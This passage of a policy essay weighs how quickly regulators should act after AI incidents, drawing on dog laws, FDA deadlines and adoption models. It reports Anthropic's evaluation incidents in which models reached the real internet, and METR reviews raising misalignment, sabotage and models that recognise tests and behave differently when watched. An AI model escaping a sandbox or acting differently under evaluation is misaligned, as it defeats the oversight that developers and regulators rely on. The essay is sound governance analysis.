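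The obvious remedy is to look at more incidents before writing the rule, which needn't mean waiting for them to happen. Anthropic reported three break-ins in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set of records that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass looked for signs of internet access in roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

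All four cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Four cases with the same cause are a much better basis for a rule than one vivid case. But Anthropic learned of the January incident about seven months late, and only because it was preparing records for somebody else.

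Automated monitoring won't find everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. They also warn that categories go out of date. A scheme that sorted incidents by technology and predated today's language models would now put most incidents under "other", and a regulator using it could receive every report and still see no pattern.

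### How much harm a rough rule prevents

The third premise follows from arithmetic, if the rules do anything at all. Suppose again that a product causes one unit of harm a month when the first incident occurs, and that its use doubles every six months. If nothing changes until month 12, the harm comes to about 26 units. Now suppose a regulator brings in a rule every three months, and each rule removes half of the harm that remains. The first-year total is then:

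3.6 + 5.1/2 + 7.2/4 + 10.1/8 ≈ 9.2 units

Without any rules, harm in the four quarters would be 3.6, 5.1, 7.2 and 10.1. The fourth rule takes effect at the end of the year, too late to change the total.

Halving the harm each time is optimistic, so the table also gives weaker rules.

| Share of remaining harm that each rule removes | Harm in the first year |
|---|---|
| Half | 9.2 |
| A quarter | 15.7 |
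| A tenth | 21.4 |
| None | 26 |

Rules that are mostly wrong can therefore still be worth having. Even rules that remove a tenth of the harm each time avoid between four and five units, though this has to be weighed against the burden on firms of complying with four new rules in a year. If the rules remove nothing, the harm stays at 26 units and firms still bear that burden.

The quick regulator also has to keep issuing rules to stay ahead. Suppose the slow regulator's single rule ends the harm completely in month 12, while the quick regulator stops after its fourth rule, with a sixteenth of the harm left. Use of the product continues to double, and about 19 months later the total harm under the quick regulator exceeds the total under the slow one.

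A useless quick rule does the most damage if people believe it has solved the problem. If that delays the real rule from month 12 to month 24, the total rises from 26 units to about 130. This delay is a bigger risk than wasted compliance costs, and the model can't estimate how likely it is.

### Rules made in haste

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is the standard example of a hasty law. It followed a series of attacks on people, some of them fatal, and came into force on 12 August 1991, which the law firm Reeds Solicitors notes was unusually quick. The Act bans certain types of dog. If the authorities seize a dog that appears to be a banned type, the courts presume that it is unless the owner proves otherwise. Two British veterinary associations, BVA and BSAVA (2023), object that controlling dogs by breed is not evidence-based.

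*Pavlovian innovation, pet solutions and economizing on rationality* (Hood and Lodge, 2005) uses dangerous dogs as a case study in how politicians come up with new rules. The title names three possible explanations: politicians react by reflex, reach for a solution they already favoured, or save themselves the effort of working out a better one.

The Act was passed too quickly, and it also proved hard to correct. In 1997 Parliament gave courts more freedom to spare dogs of the banned types, but the ban itself stayed. In September 2023, after 10 deaths in two years were linked to the XL Bully, the prime minister announced that it would become the fifth banned type. The government was extending the list after 32 years, even though critics had long questioned whether a dog's type was the right thing to regulate. The Act may still have prevented some attacks, because officials can apply a ban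 on types before a dog has bitten anyone.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made a similar complaint about finance in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Congress passed the Act in July 2002, a month after the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted an enormous accounting fraud. Among other things, the Act required company audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors and barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. Romano reviewed the existing research and found that most of it gave little reason to expect these measures to help. The ideas had been around for years, and their supporters used the scandals to get them into law.

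Her finding complicates the case for having drafts ready before an incident, as many of the fast authorities did when the Grok images appeared. A draft may have gone unused because nobody had time for it or because its supporters failed to persuade anyone that it would work, and few people check which after an incident.

Neither Act proves that haste makes rules worse, because nobody knows what a slower legislature would have passed. Drug approvals allow a better test. A 1992 American law set the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for acting on 90 per cent of applications for new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a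 black-box warning, the strongest kind the agency requires.

These estimates rest on few cases, and the margin of error for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to almost 28. FDA staff also disputed some of the data soon after the study appeared. The pattern may also reflect which drugs are approved close to the deadline. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to be among them, and drugs that are hard to assess may be riskier whatever the agency does. It would be fairer to compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved soon after a missed one, which were presumably difficult as well.

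*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Both results could be right. The same law made drug companies pay fees that helped fund the reviews, so most reviews may have improved while rushed ones got worse. Carpenter seems to have held a similar view. He told the Harvard News Office (2008) that safety might improve if the agency relied less on deadlines and more on steady growth in its resources.

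The drug evidence is a reason to be wary of deadlines, which also seem to speed up rulemaking, but it applies only loosely to rules on AI. A rushed FDA decision may let a dangerous drug onto the market, while a regulator that rushes out a safety rule more often restricts something harmless. The main lesson is probably that a legislature that sets a regulator a tight deadline should also pay for the staff to meet it.

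### Should a hasty rule expire?

The usual way to deal with haste is to make a rule provisional, like the circuit breakers that the SEC approved in 2010. An expiry date makes the rule's supporters show later that the rule is worth keeping, though it doesn't improve the rule itself. Romano recommended expiry dates for laws passed in a crisis. If the Dangerous Dogs Act had been due to expire after three years, Parliament would have had to ask in 1994 whether banning types of dog was working.

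John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano in 2012 that expiry dates would mostly help the financial industry. He argued that investors are numerous and badly organised, so they can win against the banks only in the brief period of anger after a crash. An expiry date would give the banks a second chance to fight the law once the public had lost interest.

Coffee's objection seems stronger for frontier AI than for dogs. A few wealthy companies would bear most of the cost of a rule on AI developers, and they would certainly get involved when it came up for renewal. Most of the people it protects wouldn't know it existed. For such a rule, a compulsory review with published evidence is safer than automatic expiry. Expiry suits a rule with no powerful opponents, where the greater danger is that everyone forgets it.

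### Who gets heard when rules change quickly

Fast rules may also escape consultation and review by the courts. This is partly a practical problem, because consultation catches mistakes. After only a month of comments, China's internet regulator dropped its impossible demand that AI output be true. If this were the only objection, a regulator could decide how long to consult by weighing the mistakes against the harm a faster rule would prevent.

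But people also have a claim to be heard before a rule binds them, even if nothing they say changes it. Critics of Brazil's electoral court object to who made the rules as well as to their content, and pointing to the harm the rules prevented doesn't answer the first objection.

A regulator can partly answer this objection by consulting afterwards. American agencies with good cause for urgency can issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect immediately while the public comments on it. This works best where people can recover from a mistake. A company can relaunch a product it had to pause for a month, but if a court blocks a politician's account in the last week of a campaign, the politician can't regain that time. The harder a rule's effects are to undo, the more a regulator should consult before issuing it, even if some harm continues in the meantime.

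Frequent revision also favours organisations with the money and staff to take part in every round. When the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing a law they had worked hard to get passed. They have to defend it each time somebody reopens it. A large company can keep a team in Brussels to follow every revision, but a charity with two policy staff may miss an important consultation. Fixed dates for revision help a little because small organisations can plan for them.

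### Is political will doing the work?

Even if industries with fast regulators had fewer accidents, speed might not be the reason. A government that cares about a problem tends to hire good staff, pay for inspections and pass rules quickly, and the inspections might account for the whole difference.

Political will can also make speed look worse than it is. The ministers behind the Dangerous Dogs Act had plenty of it, but much of it was a desire to be seen doing something. If hasty rules mostly come from governments with that motive, the motive may be more to blame for the rules' flaws than the haste is. A simple comparison of fast and slow governments could therefore find either group doing better without showing whether speed made the difference.

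To separate the effect of speed from the effect of concern, a researcher would need cases where speed varied for reasons unrelated to how much people cared. Legal deadlines come fairly close, which makes the drug study valuable despite its problems. The calendars of American state legislatures might also work. A few states, including Texas, normally hold a regular session only every other year. If an incident happens just after a session ends, any new law has to wait well over a year, however angry people are. Comparing later harm in those states with harm in states where the legislature was sitting would give a cleaner estimate of the delay's effect, provided that state agencies couldn't respond without a new law.

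Institutions would still matter even if political will turned out to matter more. Public attention usually fades after an incident, and a regulator with the power to act can get more done before it does. This is plausible, but it rests on cases like Brazil's electoral court, where the powers and the public pressure came at the same time.

### Learning by using a technology or by waiting

Two economic models reach opposite conclusions about how quickly to adopt AI when nobody knows how harmful it is, mostly because their assumptions about learning differ.

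The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that governments learn about harm only by letting people use AI. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of use, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is greater than b. In the first period the government allows a share x of full adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out is also x. If no harm appears, the government lowers its estimate of the probability that AI is harmful to:

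μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

For example, if the government's estimate starts at 20 per cent and it allows half of full adoption, a period without trouble lowers the estimate to about 11 per cent.

When the government can withdraw AI as soon as harm appears, full adoption is worthwhile in Gans's payoff equation if the chance of harm, μ, is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d is the damage and δ is the weight the government gives the second period. (The draft states this result with a minus sign in the denominator, but the equation gives a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning, the threshold rises to about 39 per cent, because the first period reveals whether AI is harmful and the government can withdraw it before the second.

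The best first step is smaller when nobody can undo adoption. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of harm, it is about 69 per cent of full adoption instead of all of it. If the chance of harm is 26 per cent, a government that could learn nothing wouldn't adopt AI at all, but one that learns from use should still allow about 47 per cent of full adoption.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date that doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted AI, and some of those industries may then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. This learning can be slow, because if a disaster that is coming takes ten years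 to arrive on average, a decade without one only lowers the estimated chance that it is coming from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally be adopted more slowly. Its capacity for harm grows with its abilities, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When regulators can't set a different tax for each industry, they suggest that it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

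The right model depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, points out that it is hard to know whether AI will replace workers without putting it on the market. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as drugs but work less well where AI changes how people behave. For example, a chatbot that makes school essays harder to assess might demotivate pupils, but over several years it might also teach them better.

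The frontier AI incidents fit neither model well. Most happened during testing or internal use, so regulators could have learned from them before anyone adopted the AI models. But the tests caused the damage at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's four break-ins. In Gans's comparison, the only drawback of learning in a laboratory is the time it takes, which is no longer true for the strongest AI models.

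In both models, the absence of reported harm also counts as evidence of safety. But Anthropic heard nothing about its January break-in for seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. A government that learns from the use of AI has to be able to detect harm, or a lack of reports will make it more confident without justification.

Neither model includes a slow regulator. In Gans's model, the government withdraws AI as soon as it learns of the harm. If it needed another period to pass a rule, even a technology that anyone could switch off would in effect be irreversible, and the more cautious numbers would apply. Faster institutions therefore also make it safer to adopt a promising technology early. But a government that overestimates its own speed will allow too much too soon. Few of the regulators that dealt with platforms or frontier AI got a general rule into force within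 a year of the first incident, so most governments should probably plan as if adoption were hard to reverse.

### When one event is too many

If a single event could kill thousands of people, a rule written in response comes too late for them, however quickly officials write it. The formula for harm during a lag applies only when harm builds up gradually. For a sudden catastrophe, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens before a rule is in place.

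Speed still helps if a warning comes first. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one per cent a year. If regulators take three years after the warning to bring in an effective rule, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is about three per cent. Taking one year instead lowers it to one per cent. Without a warning, only precautions already in place can help, such as keeping the most dangerous models off the internet or not training them.

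Organisations do sometimes learn from things that haven't happened. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, explains how. One method is to study a single event in depth, by collecting many people's accounts of it and examining the decisions along the way as well as the outcome. Another is to study near misses and imagined events. What happened is only one of the things that could have happened, so a near miss like the one before the Dulles crash is also evidence.

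Near misses are difficult to interpret because they can either alarm or reassure people. When a pilot swerves in time to avoid a collision, people may conclude that the danger was real or that pilots can be expected to swerve in time. OpenAI seems to have drawn the reassuring conclusion in July 2026, when it first responded by repairing the overloaded service and continuing to test.

Evaluations are the other substitute for accidents. Developers test whether a model could do something catastrophic, or would try to, then publish an assessment of the risk. The easiest way to judge how well this works is to look at what outside reviewers rely on when they check the assessments. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's.

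In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it was reassured by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the same model, METR also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

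So the evaluators were themselves learning from use, which evaluations are supposed to make unnecessary. A few weeks without incidents provide decent evidence against a common problem, but very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a hundred years, or about a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't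 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review that relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers' reasoning matters more than their verdict. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and somebody has to assess the risk again.

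Better tests would help, but researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model that knows it is being tested might behave differently.

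Evaluations seem a reasonable substitute for accidents in showing whether a model can do something, such as break out of a particular test environment, but they are a poor guide to what it would choose to do outside a test. Regulators can't count on learning about that second kind of risk quickly enough, so they have to limit what the model can access.

Even a good evaluation can come late. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. This time METR had extensive access to private data, and it thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. The review came out 113 days after 15 July. A developer could have trained a stronger model by then, which the warning would not have covered.
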